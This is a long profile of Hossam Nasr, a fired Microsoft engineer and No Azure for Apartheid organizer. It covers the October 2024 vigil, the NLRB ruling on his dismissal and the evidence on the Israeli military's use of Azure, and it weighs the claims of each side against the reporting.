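# Hossam Nasr: from Microsoft software engineer to No Azure for Apartheid organizer

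## How a Microsoft engineer became a workplace organizer

Hossam Nasr is a software engineer and an organizer of No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign of current and former Microsoft workers who want the company to end its contracts with the Israeli military and government. He worked at Microsoft for three years, until the company fired him in October 2024, hours after he helped hold a vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. He has since become one of the campaign's main public voices. When Microsoft withdrew some services from the Israeli military in September 2025, he spoke about it in Democracy Now!'s *After Protests, Microsoft Cuts Off Israel's Access to Cloud Services* (2025). He was still protesting that November at the company's Ignite conference in San Francisco, where he appears in Radio Free's *Microsoft workers refuse to be complicit in the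 genocide* (2025).

As its name suggests, the campaign accuses Israel of practicing apartheid against Palestinians and Microsoft of helping it do so through Azure, its cloud platform. Nasr also calls the war in Gaza a genocide. Israel rejects that word and describes the war as self-defense against Hamas, as Todd Bishop (2025) noted in *Inside the Microsoft protests*, his interview with Nasr for the Seattle technology site GeekWire.

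### Egypt, Harvard and Azure Functions

Nasr grew up in Egypt and came to the United States for college. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported in *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* (2024) that Nasr graduated from Harvard in 2021 and is a co-organizer of Harvard Alumni for Palestine. In 2025, after Microsoft had fired him, Nasr told Maximillian Alvarez of the labor podcast *Working People* that he had done a little organizing as a student. Microsoft was his first job after college.

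On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Nasr listed a computer science degree and, as of May 2024, a job as a software engineer on Azure Functions. Through Azure, Microsoft rents storage, computing power and AI services to customers who do not want to buy and run their own servers. With Azure Functions, one product on that platform, a developer uploads a small piece of code and Azure runs it whenever a certain event occurs, such as a visitor opening a web page or a new file arriving. The developer does not have to manage a server. Microsoft's *Accelerate and simplify serverless application development* lists uses that include websites, data-processing pipelines and machine learning workflows.

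Some of Nasr's work was public. Ecosyste.ms' *Azure/azure-functions-nodejs-library issues and pull requests*, an index of activity on one of the product's open-source libraries, has several entries under his name from around 2023. They concern Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. He proposed code for "hooks", which let developers run their own code just before or after a function runs, and he added tests and documentation notes for version 20 of Node.js. The hooks were meant for a new programming model that Microsoft released on September 27, 2023 (*Generally Available*, 2023). Microsoft released preview support for Node.js 20 the same day (*Public preview*, 2023). It is less clear how much of his code ended up in the product, because the index marks his hook proposals as closed, which can mean accepted or dropped, and another developer later opened a proposal with almost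 the same title.

This was general-purpose software, useful to any customer who writes JavaScript. An engineer in that position doesn't choose, and usually doesn't know, who will use the tools they build, a point the campaign would later emphasize.

### The contracts, and the campaign at Google and Amazon

Worker protests over cloud sales to Israel began at Google and Amazon, which in 2021 signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services. Microsoft had competed for the contract and lost. That October, Google and Amazon workers condemned the deal in an anonymous public letter, and their effort grew into a campaign called No Tech for Apartheid, supported by the advocacy groups Jewish Voice for Peace and MPower Change. The workers argued that the contract had so little oversight that the government could use the services for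 surveillance or violence. Google said the contract covered ordinary work by government ministries on its commercial cloud and was not directed at weapons or intelligence. In April 2024 the campaign staged sit-ins at Google offices, and Google fired more than 50 workers afterward.

Microsoft's business with Israel ran under separate agreements, including some with the Ministry of Defense that the company describes as standard commercial contracts. One military user of Azure was Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, which intercepts and analyzes communications. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, dates the first allegations about the unit's use of Azure to August 2025, when The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on it. That was fifteen months after No Azure for Apartheid launched, so Nasr and his colleagues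 started with much less information.

### From emails to pressure

Nearly everything known about Nasr's turn to organizing comes from Nasr himself, mostly from his conversation with Alvarez almost two years after the events. He was speaking to a sympathetic host and probably made the story a little neater. Still, it agrees with a shorter version he gave five months earlier, and a colleague's experience was similar.

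Nasr said he started out with advice he had often heard as an Arab Muslim immigrant, which was to keep his head down, rise through the ranks, and speak up once he had some power. He says he never quite accepted this, but he did think there was a balance to strike between using the voice he already had and staying inconspicuous enough to get promoted.

That calculation ended for Nasr on October 7, 2023, the day of the Hamas-led attack on Israel and the start of the war in Gaza. On the first business day afterwards, he recalled, he opened an email from his leadership that said "we stand with Israel" and had a banner with an Israeli flag asking for donations. The senders were presumably responding to the attack, which had killed about 1,200 people in Israel, but Nasr was angry that the message didn't mention Palestinians or the occupation. As the deaths in Gaza mounted, he noticed the same omission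 in what his school and elected officials said. He decided to speak about Palestine at every opportunity, at work and on the streets of Seattle, whatever it did to his career.

At first Nasr used what he calls the "so-called proper channels", emailing his leadership, talking to his managers and asking questions. Meanwhile, more than 1,000 employees signed a petition asking Microsoft's leadership to publicly endorse a ceasefire. Nasr concluded "very, very quickly" that this route was a dead end.

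Nisreen Jaradat, who joined Microsoft in 2018 and later became an organizer with the campaign, had been trying to raise concerns inside the company for longer than Nasr. Jaradat told Alvarez that a 2021 petition for a human rights review of the company's Israeli contracts, which Jaradat signed, had no result. Jaradat then filed tickets with human resources and approached the legal team alone, but those efforts "fizzled out" too. Jaradat is not a neutral witness, but the account suggests that Nasr's frustration was about more than one unresponsive manager or one bad month.

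Nasr became convinced by this that executives respond to pressure but not to appeals to their humanity, and that the pressure has to be collective. Describing the main lesson he had drawn from the war, he said, "We are not outnumbered. We are out organized." He wanted to build something that would outlast any one person's outburst.

In the earlier interview, for The New Arab's *Ex-Microsoft employees expose company's role in Gaza genocide* (2025), Nasr said the group's complaint had also changed. The internal protests had been about recognition, meaning whether and how Microsoft talked about Palestinians. The workers who formed the campaign turned to what Microsoft sold. This also changed their strategy, because a company can weigh the money from a contract against the trouble it brings. Nasr said the campaign will succeed only if taking part in what he calls genocide becomes "more costly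 than profitable".

Emails to managers had gotten nowhere, but that didn't show that pressure would work. The nearest test was the campaign at Google and Amazon. By the spring of 2024, it had drawn a great deal of attention but had not ended Project Nimbus, and dozens of Google workers had lost their jobs. Nasr and the others still copied its model. Nimbus may have been an unusually hard target because, by the Israeli government's account, its terms bar the two companies from halting service in response to a boycott.

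### "A Marriage Made in Hell"

The Microsoft workers who felt as Nasr did found one another and organized for a few months under the banner of No Tech for Apartheid. They spent that time mainly researching Microsoft's ties to Israel, and their first public action was to release the results as a report, No Azure for Apartheid's *A Marriage Made in Hell*. The title plays on a remark by the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, quoted in The Left Berlin's *Microsoft's dark cloud*. He called the relationship between Israel and Microsoft "a marriage made in heaven, but recognized here on earth".

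The report's stated purposes were to expose what the group calls Microsoft's complicity in apartheid and genocide, and to connect technology workers to the campaign. It was therefore as much a recruiting document as a piece of research, and its intended readers included the group's coworkers. The group introduced itself as workers at Microsoft and its subsidiaries and as part of the broader No Tech for Apartheid movement. It argued that Microsoft employees in particular should act because their company was leading advances in AI, which left them "morally obligated" to guide the ethics of the technology and its lasting effects.

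Nasr says the report came before No Azure for Apartheid officially launched. But the report already uses that name and directs readers to the campaign, so the report and the launch probably came close together.

### The launch and the four demands

The campaign formally launched in May 2024 with a petition to Microsoft. The signers wrote that work like theirs "has the potential to enable any company and any organization to inflict harm", as quoted by Michael Arria (2025) in *Meet the fired Microsoft employees challenging the company's complicity*. On this view, engineers who build general tools bear some responsibility for where those tools end up, even if they had no part in selling them. According to the organizers, 2,000 Microsoft workers had signed by August 2025.

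There were four demands. Nasr listed them for The New Arab, and the fuller wording is in an open letter to the company, No Azure for Apartheid's *Microsoft*:

1. End all Azure contracts and partnerships with the Israeli military and government. The campaign's slogan for this is "IOF off Azure", where IOF stands for "Israeli Occupation Forces", its name for the Israeli military.
2. Disclose all ties to the Israeli state, military and technology industry, weapons manufacturers included, and commission an independent audit of them. The audit would measure Microsoft's contracts against the Geneva Conventions, the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, and the company's own human rights statement.
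3. Call publicly for an immediate and permanent ceasefire, as the earlier petition had asked.
4. Protect Palestinian, Arab, Muslim and allied employees, along with pro-Palestinian speech and fundraising on company platforms.

The first demand is the broadest. It covers the whole Israeli government, including civilian ministries, and applies regardless of what the audit in the second demand finds. So the campaign's case for leaving does not depend on proof that a particular Azure service contributed to a particular killing. Someone who thinks Microsoft should cut off only customers who break its rules could accept the second demand and reject the first. The campaign's favorite precedent, cited in its open letter, is Microsoft's 1986 divestment from apartheid South Africa, which supports the broader position.

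Microsoft could have met the third and fourth demands without giving up any contracts. Both address the situation Nasr first objected to, in which the company had spoken up for one side and, in his view, unfairly treated employees who spoke up for the other.

The petition ran into trouble on its first day, according to Abdo Mohamed, a researcher and data scientist who was among the campaign's early organizers. The group had posted it on Microsoft's internal network and created short links to it. Mohamed said someone filed a complaint in the category for faults affecting several regions at once, and the company took the links down. It later shut the campaign's internal website too. Nasr said Microsoft had cited its policy on short links, but that the same policy required it to ask a link's owners before removing anything. When the workers pointed this out, he said, the company dropped the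 requirement from the policy. Both men took this as proof that Microsoft was bending its rules to silence them. Their account, if accurate, is awkward for the company, but to show selective enforcement they would need an example of another group whose links broke the same rule and stayed up, and they gave none.

The New Arab calls Nasr and Mohamed, who is also from Egypt, "the founders" of the movement, then a few paragraphs later describes them as early organizers. Nasr calls himself "one of the first organizers" and has said that the campaign began with himself and "a handful of others". Co-founder seems a fair description, as long as it doesn't imply that the two started the campaign alone. Anna Hattle, another of the fired workers on Alvarez's podcast, said that many of the people behind the later protests had stayed out of view.

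Nasr was more exposed than they were. He was speaking to the press and posting about Microsoft under his own name, and he said the company had investigated and penalized him for it before the fall of 2024. He told Alvarez that he never set out to get fired but came to see it as a likely consequence and was ready to accept it, though he had not expected to be fired over a vigil.

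## The October 2024 vigil and the dispute over Nasr's dismissal

On the evening of October 24, 2024, Microsoft fired Nasr and his fellow organizer Abdo Mohamed by phone, a few hours after their lunchtime vigil at its Redmond headquarters. Microsoft says the two men ignored instructions to hold the event elsewhere. Nasr and Mohamed say the company fired them in retaliation for speaking up for Palestinians.

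The most detailed account from outside the dispute is a legal memo from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026). The NLRB is the federal agency that enforces the law on workers' collective action. Its lawyers wrote the memo after a worker, apparently one of the two men, filed a charge over the firings. The public copy redacts names, so it is unclear which of them filed it.

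### Earlier investigations and a call on Nadella

Nasr said Microsoft had previously investigated and punished him for pro-Palestinian posts on its internal social network, according to Common Dreams' *Microsoft Fires 2 Employees Over Gaza Vigil*. The Jerusalem Post's *Microsoft fires two employees after they held non-permitted vigil to Palestinian 'martyrs'*, citing Nasr's own social media, reports that there was more than one investigation. Most of the public information about these cases comes from Nasr.

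As evidence of a double standard, Nasr described two posts containing the phrase "river to the sea" that he says Microsoft treated differently. The phrase refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean, which includes Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. Many Palestinians use it as a call for freedom, while many Jews hear a call to destroy Israel. Some Israeli politicians have used similar words to claim the same land for Israel. An employer could reasonably ban or allow the phrase, but would have trouble defending a rule that depended on who used it. Microsoft declined to comment on the posts, so it is hard to tell whether the company applied a double standard or was reacting to something else in one of them.

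Microsoft answers that it has disciplined employees for statements "on multiple sides of these issues", as quoted in KENS 5's *Microsoft workers fired after pro-Palestinian event speak out*, but it gave no examples. The NLRB lawyers' account of the worker who filed the charge supports the company somewhat better. According to the lawyers, this worker regularly emailed senior leaders and posted internally about the war from 2023 on. Microsoft disciplined the worker for two comments that the lawyers call offensive, but not for the other messages or for helping to launch No Azure for Apartheid. If that's right, Microsoft tolerated a good deal of pro-Palestinian speech from at least one of the organizers before it fired anyone.

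Months before the vigil, an outside group, StopAntisemitism, had also called on Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to take action against Nasr. O'Brien, who describes it as a watchdog group, reported that it objected to Nasr's public stances on Israel. No Azure for Apartheid calls it an "anti-Palestinian doxxing group", meaning one that publishes people's personal information to expose them to harassment. Microsoft did not fire Nasr until months later, so the appeal alone evidently did not cause his dismissal.

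### The vigil

The organizers sent a calendar invitation to all Microsoft employees and advertised the event on social media. According to the NLRB memo, the invitation described a walkout, a vigil, speakers and a fundraiser on the Redmond campus. It presented the event as opposition to the technology industry's support for what it called "Israel's apartheid and genocide".

Microsoft's security staff told the organizers beforehand that they could not hold the event on company property and suggested public property nearby. In an email exchange, security gave three reasons: the organizers had advertised the event to people outside the company, Microsoft had not authorized it, and an outside organization was sponsoring it. Security repeatedly asked the organizers to move as they were setting up, but they held the event there anyway.

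By the campaign's count, more than 200 people attended in person or online. The program included a poem by a Palestinian poet and tributes to people who had died in Gaza, and the event was also a fundraiser for humanitarian relief. Mohamed told O'Brien that many people at Microsoft had lost relatives and friends and the company had given them no place to grieve together. Nasr said the event was also meant to call attention to what he calls Microsoft's complicity in genocide through the Israeli military's use of its technology.

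In his speech, as he recalled it on Democracy Now! a year later, Nasr told the crowd that people often asked whether he was scared of being fired, arrested or deported. He responded with questions including "Are you not scared of being silent in the face of this genocide?" He also asked what his listeners would one day tell their children and grandchildren, and called the war "the Holocaust of our time". He says he had no idea that he would lose his job at Microsoft that night.

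That evening StopAntisemitism posted that Nasr had left Microsoft. Microsoft phoned him at about 9 p.m. to tell him he was fired, roughly an hour and a half after the post, according to his call log. Mohamed got a call too. He was in the United States on a work visa and told O'Brien that he had two months to find a new job or face deportation.

### Where the accounts differ

In its first statement, the next day, Microsoft said only that it had ended the employment of "some individuals in accordance with internal policy" and cited privacy for not saying more. It gave a fuller reason when Nasr and Mohamed held a news conference at the Washington state office of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights group. In the statement that KENS 5 published, Microsoft said it offers employees many ways to be heard, but that they must follow company policy and not disrupt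 business, including by disturbing colleagues' work with "bull horns and speakers" in public areas. It said it had acted "without regard to viewpoint" and fired the organizers because they disregarded its policies, which it had explained in advance, and its instruction to gather on public property.

Nobody disputes that the event lacked Microsoft's authorization, but the two sides disagree about whether it should have needed special permission. The campaign says the organizers followed the rules of the Employee Give Campaign, a company program for raising money for charity. Mohamed said at the news conference that he and Nasr had studied those rules and tried to hold the event in an authorized way, but "did not get a clear answer on what policy we were violating". The emails that the NLRB lawyers describe are compatible with his account. Security gave the organizers reasons, but an employee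 can't tell from a reason such as "an outside group is sponsoring this" which written rule forbids the event. Still, the organizers must have known what security wanted them to do.

Microsoft has a better case on the loudspeakers than on the disruption. The lawyers record that the event had amplification and a large crowd, but neither they nor Microsoft's public statement identifies anyone whose work it interrupted, and the gathering took place at lunchtime. The company may have meant that amplified speech on an office campus is disruptive in itself. That is a reasonable rule for an employer, but breaking it is a weaker charge than stopping colleagues from working.

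The two sides also mean different things by a warning. Microsoft told the organizers to move, and the campaign itself says the company threatened to call the police. Neither the company's statement nor the memo mentions anyone telling Nasr or Mohamed that they would be fired if they stayed. An experienced employee could guess that defying security might get him fired, but Nasr's surprise at the speed and severity of the punishment is at least believable.

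The workers' comparison of the vigil with other charity events is central to their claim of unequal treatment. They told O'Brien that it was similar to fundraisers that Microsoft approves, which seems fair as far as the fundraising goes. But the invitation also called for a walkout and attacked the industry's dealings with Israel, and Nasr said openly that the vigil was partly about Microsoft's own conduct. A better comparison would be a protest on another subject that employees advertised to the public and held on campus after security had told them to leave. The NLRB memo contains no such case, so it can't show whether Microsoft would have been more lenient with a different cause.

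### The apparent leak

Based on its post, StopAntisemitism seems to have known about Nasr's firing before he did. The campaign asked Microsoft to explain the leak and what it called "apparent collusion" with the group, to investigate the human resources department, and to share the results with all employees. O'Brien asked StopAntisemitism how it had learned of the firing and got no immediate reply. Microsoft has apparently never explained it publicly.

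Someone in human resources or management could have tipped off the group, which would be a serious breach of confidentiality. A coworker could also have noticed that Nasr's account had been shut off and passed on the news without help from the people who made the decision. Either leak would show that somebody inside Microsoft was in touch with the group or with someone close to it, but not that the group had influenced the decision. The post suggests that Microsoft had made the decision by about half past seven, only hours after the vigil.

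### The labor board case

The campaign demanded that Microsoft rehire both men and apologize, and CAIR joined the call. Microsoft said it did not intend to reverse its decision, and it has not rehired Nasr. The firings led to the labor board charge, which alleged retaliation, but no lawsuit over them is publicly known. The NLRB docket, *Microsoft Corporation* (2025), shows that an individual filed the charge on April 22, 2025, two days before the six-month deadline.

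The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In practice, they must be trying to improve their pay, their working conditions or some other part of their situation as employees. In the memo, dated July 10, 2026, the NLRB lawyers concluded that the vigil did not qualify. They identified its aims as pressing Microsoft to cut ties with the Israeli government, raising awareness of conditions in Gaza and raising money for relief, none of which concerned the employees' own jobs.

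The campaign's demand for the protection of employees did concern jobs, but the vigil invitation did not link to it directly. The invitation linked to a digital toolkit, which linked to the petition from May that contained the demand. The NLRB lawyers compared this with a 2024 case in which the board ruled that Home Depot could not make an employee remove a "BLM" (Black Lives Matter) message from a work apron. Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026), written by management-side lawyers, explains that the board saw that message as growing out of complaints about racial discrimination at that very store. Under the Home Depot decision, only one of a protest's objectives has to be about working conditions, even if others matter more. The NLRB lawyers found that two links leading to an old petition did not make employee safety an objective of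 the vigil.

The worker who filed the charge also argued that Microsoft's relationship with Israel could damage its reputation and then its finances, which could in turn reduce employees' pay and benefits. The lawyers found this connection too remote. They added that the law doesn't generally protect attempts to change a company's products or overall direction, even when these affect its finances. This matters beyond the vigil, because the campaign's main purpose is to change whom Microsoft sells to. An invitation that put the treatment of Muslim and Arab employees first would have had a much better chance of protection, at least under the Home Depot decision.

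The lawyers told the agency's Seattle office to dismiss the charge unless the worker withdrew it. Their memo became public in late August, when Braden Campbell (2026) reported on it for the legal news service Law360 in *NLRB Atty OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings*. Elias Decker (2026), a Harvard law student, noted in the OnLabor blog post *September 4, 2026* that such memos are not binding but show how the agency's general counsel is likely to approach an issue. In McCarter's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest*, the labor lawyer Hugh Murray says that these cases depend heavily on their facts and that a board under another administration could decide differently.

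The general counsel, Crystal Carey, appears as one of Microsoft's lawyers in a separate retaliation case from May 2025, also titled the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation* (2025). Before taking office, she agreed to stay out of cases involving her former law firm's clients for a year, according to Sludge's *Trump NLRB Pick Has History of Crushing Unions* (2025). Nothing in the public record shows that she took part in the vigil case. The memo mentions her view that the board should overturn the Home Depot decision, but the lawyers did not rely on that view. They found the vigil unprotected even under the existing decision.

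### Microsoft's motive

The lawyers also considered whether Microsoft's stated reason was a pretext, and found too little evidence that it was. They saw no hostility toward the petition or toward earlier messages that the law might have protected. But a pretext matters in this kind of case when it hides a reason the law forbids, and the lawyers had already decided that a protest about Gaza was not protected. If Microsoft had fired the two men only because executives were tired of hearing about Palestine, it probably would not have broken this law. The memo is therefore good evidence that the firings were lawful under the Act, but much weaker evidence for Microsoft's claim that it ignored the men's views.

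There are still reasons to take Microsoft's explanation seriously. The company told the organizers to move, offered them an alternative and asked again on the day, and many employers would fire someone for refusing. It also fired Mohamed, although the StopAntisemitism appeal that O'Brien reported was about Nasr. This suggests that the reason was the vigil, which the two had in common. Lauren Rosenblatt reported for the Seattle Times that Microsoft again cited policy violations when it fired workers over a sit-in in August 2025.

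But breaking a rule may explain why Microsoft punished Nasr without explaining why it fired him, when it could have issued a warning or suspension for a peaceful lunchtime event. His earlier discipline might properly have counted against him, as it would for any employee with a record. Managers might also have welcomed a reason to dismiss a persistent critic. Both could be true, and the speed of the decision fits either. Microsoft has not released its internal messages from that afternoon, which would probably show which mattered more.

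## What Nasr says Microsoft's technology does, and what the evidence shows

When Nasr spoke at the vigil in October 2024, the public knew little about how the Israeli military used Microsoft's products. Most of the evidence came out over the following year. The Associated Press ran one investigation, and +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, ran others with its partner site, Local Call, and with The Guardian and Drop Site News. Nasr connects their findings, saying that the military stores intercepted Palestinian communications on Azure, transcribes and translates them with Microsoft's AI, and then passes the results to systems that help select people to kill.

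Nasr has given two accounts of this. In his spring 2025 interview with Arria, he said Microsoft itself stores and translates the data and "feeds that data into AI targeting systems". On Democracy Now! that September, he said the Israeli military did these things using tools it had bought from Microsoft. The second account is closer to the reporting. Journalists found Microsoft engineers working alongside Israeli units, but did not report that the engineers passed intercepted calls to a targeting system.

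### From phone calls to airstrikes

Storage is the best-documented part of the chain. +972 Magazine's August 2025 article *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents obtained by The Guardian. Unit 8200 used to keep the calls of tens of thousands of "suspects" on its own servers. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Engineers from both organizations then built a separate area within Azure, where the unit began storing the calls of millions of Palestinians. Israeli sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

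After the article appeared, the Israeli military told +972 Magazine that it had never worked with Microsoft to store or process data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement three months earlier that it supplied Israel's Defense Ministry with cloud and AI services.

Purchase records show that Israel's Defense Ministry bought transcription and translation tools from Microsoft. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, published in January 2025, used commercial records from the ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Translation made up about half of the ministry's average monthly use of Microsoft's AI services in the first year of the war. OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which Microsoft sells through Azure, made up about a quarter, and the ministry also bought a speech-to-text tool. By March 2024, the military was using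 64 times as much of these AI services as in the month before the war. The Associated Press put the increase over the same period at nearly 200 times, so the two investigations probably measured different things.

The purchase records don't show what the military was translating. About a third of the purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which have no internet connection, and this suggests intelligence or combat work more than office paperwork. The direct evidence, reported in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), comes from an Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems. He said the military uses Azure to transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. He is anonymous, but his account fits the Microsoft usage data that the Associated Press reviewed, so the evidence supports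 Nasr's claim fairly well here.

The evidence on targeting is weaker. The same officer said analysts can check this material against the military's in-house targeting systems. For example, Azure can search a mass of text for people giving each other directions, and the military's own AI systems can then help pinpoint where they are. This connects Microsoft's product to the search for targets, but through an analyst moving between two systems rather than the automatic feed that Nasr's wording suggests.

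Nasr also told Arria that Azure "runs the target bank", the air force's databases of potential targets for airstrikes. The leaked documents list Ofek, the unit that manages those databases, as an Azure customer, but don't show what it uses Azure for. Ofek may well use it for the target bank, but it could also use it for something more routine, and Nasr has no public evidence that would settle the question.

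Three Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the military had used Unit 8200's cloud archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and that the archive often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer who had served there said that when the army wants to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the archive "is where they find the excuse". Other sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

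These allegations from people inside the system are serious, but the article does not tie the archive to a particular strike. The allegations also don't establish Nasr's claim on Democracy Now! that the systems "determine actually which people to kill". The Israeli military told the Associated Press that its analysts use AI to help identify targets and then examine them independently with senior officers. It said the tools had often helped minimize civilian casualties.

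Human review can still fail. The military says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, but one intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting mistakes caused by bad machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. He did not say whose software had produced the translations.

### The 13.6 petabytes

Nasr sometimes overstates sound findings, as he does with his best-known number. He told Arria that Microsoft stores 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes) of "mass surveillance data collected from the Palestinians". Mednick and colleagues reported the same figure, but for all the data that the Israeli military kept on Microsoft's servers in July 2024. Dozens of units buy Azure services, including naval units and the corps of military lawyers, so the total presumably includes a lot of material unrelated to intercepted calls.

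The Guardian's documents from a year later have the same limitation. By July 2025 the military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. +972 Magazine compared the Dutch total to roughly 200 million hours of audio, but said it was impossible to tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

That comparison works out to about 58 megabytes per hour of audio. At that rate, 13.6 petabytes would hold about 237 million hours if all of it were recorded calls. If only a tenth were, the archive would hold about 24 million hours, or roughly 2,700 years of continuous audio. Nasr is wrong about what the number measures, in a way that favors his side, but his claim that the military stored Palestinians' calls on a huge scale doesn't depend on that error.

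### The population registry and the permit app

Nasr also says that Azure runs two systems involved in controlling Palestinians' movement: Rolling Stone, which Israel uses for its registry of the Palestinian population, and an app that handles permits in the West Bank.

The registry claim comes almost directly from the leaked documents. According to +972 Magazine, the documents indicate that Azure maintains Rolling Stone, a system the army uses to manage the registry and the movement of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. The article does not explain what "maintains" includes.

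Nasr gave no source for the permit app when he spoke to Arria, but evidence for it has accumulated since. Palestinians use the app, Al Munasseq, to apply for permits to travel, work, get medical treatment and pass checkpoints. Applicants submit fingerprints and photographs. To prove they have returned, permit holders send a selfie with their phone's location switched on, according to Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026).

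In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator about Microsoft's handling of Israeli surveillance data. It submitted internal Microsoft files (The Irish Times, *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing*, 2025). It alleged, among other things, that Azure hosts critical components of the permit system (Law Society of Ireland, *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft*). The regulator said that month that the complaint was "currently under assessment" (Al-Monitor, *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data*, 2025).

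On December 7, 2026, two advocacy groups, Ekō and The Rights Forum, filed a second complaint, this one with the Dutch Data Protection Authority. They supported it with internal documents from a Microsoft whistleblower. The documents link the app to data at Microsoft's facility in Middenmeer, in the Netherlands, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). The groups want the regulator to investigate and take enforcement action if it finds a breach of European privacy law, which allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global turnover.

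Amnesty International's Security Lab independently found that Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands processes requests for a range of the app's functions, so the whistleblower is no longer the only source for the hosting claim. According to Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*, the groups also allege that the app collects more personal data than it needs and shares it with Israeli intelligence. That is harder to check from outside, because knowing where an app sends its requests does not reveal who reads the data afterward.

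Microsoft said it took the allegations seriously and would investigate and answer regulators' questions. The Israeli Defense Ministry agency that operates the app called it "entirely voluntary" and said Palestinians could get every service through other channels. The groups say Palestinians have to use it. This disagreement matters because agreeing to hand over fingerprints means little if the alternative is to go without a permit.

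Nasr concludes that Azure "enforces Israel's apartheid regime". Israeli officials decide who gets a permit, and Microsoft, on this evidence, supplies computers that the process runs on. One of the main questions in the dispute is whether that counts as enforcing the system or only as serving a customer.

### Microsoft's "no evidence"

Microsoft gave its main answer in an unsigned statement on May 15, 2025. Microsoft (2025) said it had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to find further facts. After interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents, it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It also said it had found no evidence that the Defense Ministry had broken its terms of service.

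The company admitted that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, or what the ministry does on clouds that other companies provide. That September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company also does not open customers' content in this type of investigation. Reviewers could therefore see how much storage the ministry was using without learning whether it held payroll files or phone calls, and they might easily find no evidence of harm even if there had been harm.

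Nasr called the statement a "PR stunt" to whitewash Microsoft's image, according to *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025). The journalists noted that Microsoft did not name the outside firm, publish its report or say whether either review had consulted the Israeli military. Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed "a little bit of transparency" but found the statement hard to reconcile with events in Gaza.

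The finding about the terms of service stood for four months. Microsoft opened a new review after the August investigation, and in September Smith wrote that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft then cut off some of those services. Davies and Abraham (2025) report in *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology* that the company told Israeli officials Unit 8200 had violated its terms by storing the surveillance data on Azure.

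The question of harm is still unresolved. Smith did not address airstrikes in his message, and the three intelligence sources contradict what Microsoft said in May. Microsoft had promised to publish the new review's factual findings, but a coalition of legal groups was still asking for the full report in December 2026, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

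Microsoft also described its dealings with the ministry as "a standard commercial relationship". The contracts may be standard, since they carry the same conditions of use as other customers' contracts, but the work looks less ordinary. Between October 2023 and June 2024 the ministry paid $10 million for 19,000 hours of Microsoft's engineering support, and internal documents described daily contact with Unit 8200 while engineers were building the unit's part of Azure. Microsoft says that this work concerned security protections it also offers to banks and retailers, that Nadella attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting, and that it did not know about the surveillance of civilians. One intelligence source doubted that Microsoft's Israeli executives could have been unaware of it, since they knew the unit had run out of room for audio files.

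### What Nasr thinks workers owe

Nasr's moral argument begins with consent. He told Arria that even weapons manufacturers let employees choose whether to work on military products, while Microsoft's engineers may contribute to killing without knowing it. He said colleagues overseas had to handle support tickets from the Israeli military or face consequences, and that the military used fake names on the tickets to hide where they came from. The claim about the tickets would be a strong point if he could document it, but so far it is his secondhand account, with no published ticket or named worker to support it.

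The complaint about consent also fits engineers who built general tools such as Azure Functions better than those Microsoft assigned to Israeli units, who knew who the customer was. But general tools have a vast number of users, and a company could hardly ask each engineer to approve every user. It would be much more feasible to tell employees when they are doing direct military support work and let them refuse it.

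Nasr's charge that Microsoft breaks its own rules has better support. The company bans the use of its services for mass surveillance of civilians, and it later said that Unit 8200 had broken its terms. Whether Microsoft broke its rule on harm is less clear. In Microsoft's summary, its rules forbid using its cloud and AI "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Read literally, that would rule out helping with any airstrike, even a lawful one against an armed fighter. Biesecker and colleagues read the ban as covering only harm that the law prohibits, in which case the answer depends on whether Israel's strikes were legal. Israel says its military follows international law.

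Nasr also says employees tried to report violations through Microsoft's own channels. One called a number it provided for human rights concerns and reached voicemail. Human Rights Watch (2025), in *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses*, argues that Microsoft had "ample reason" to look more closely at its Israeli business, given years of reporting on the risks.

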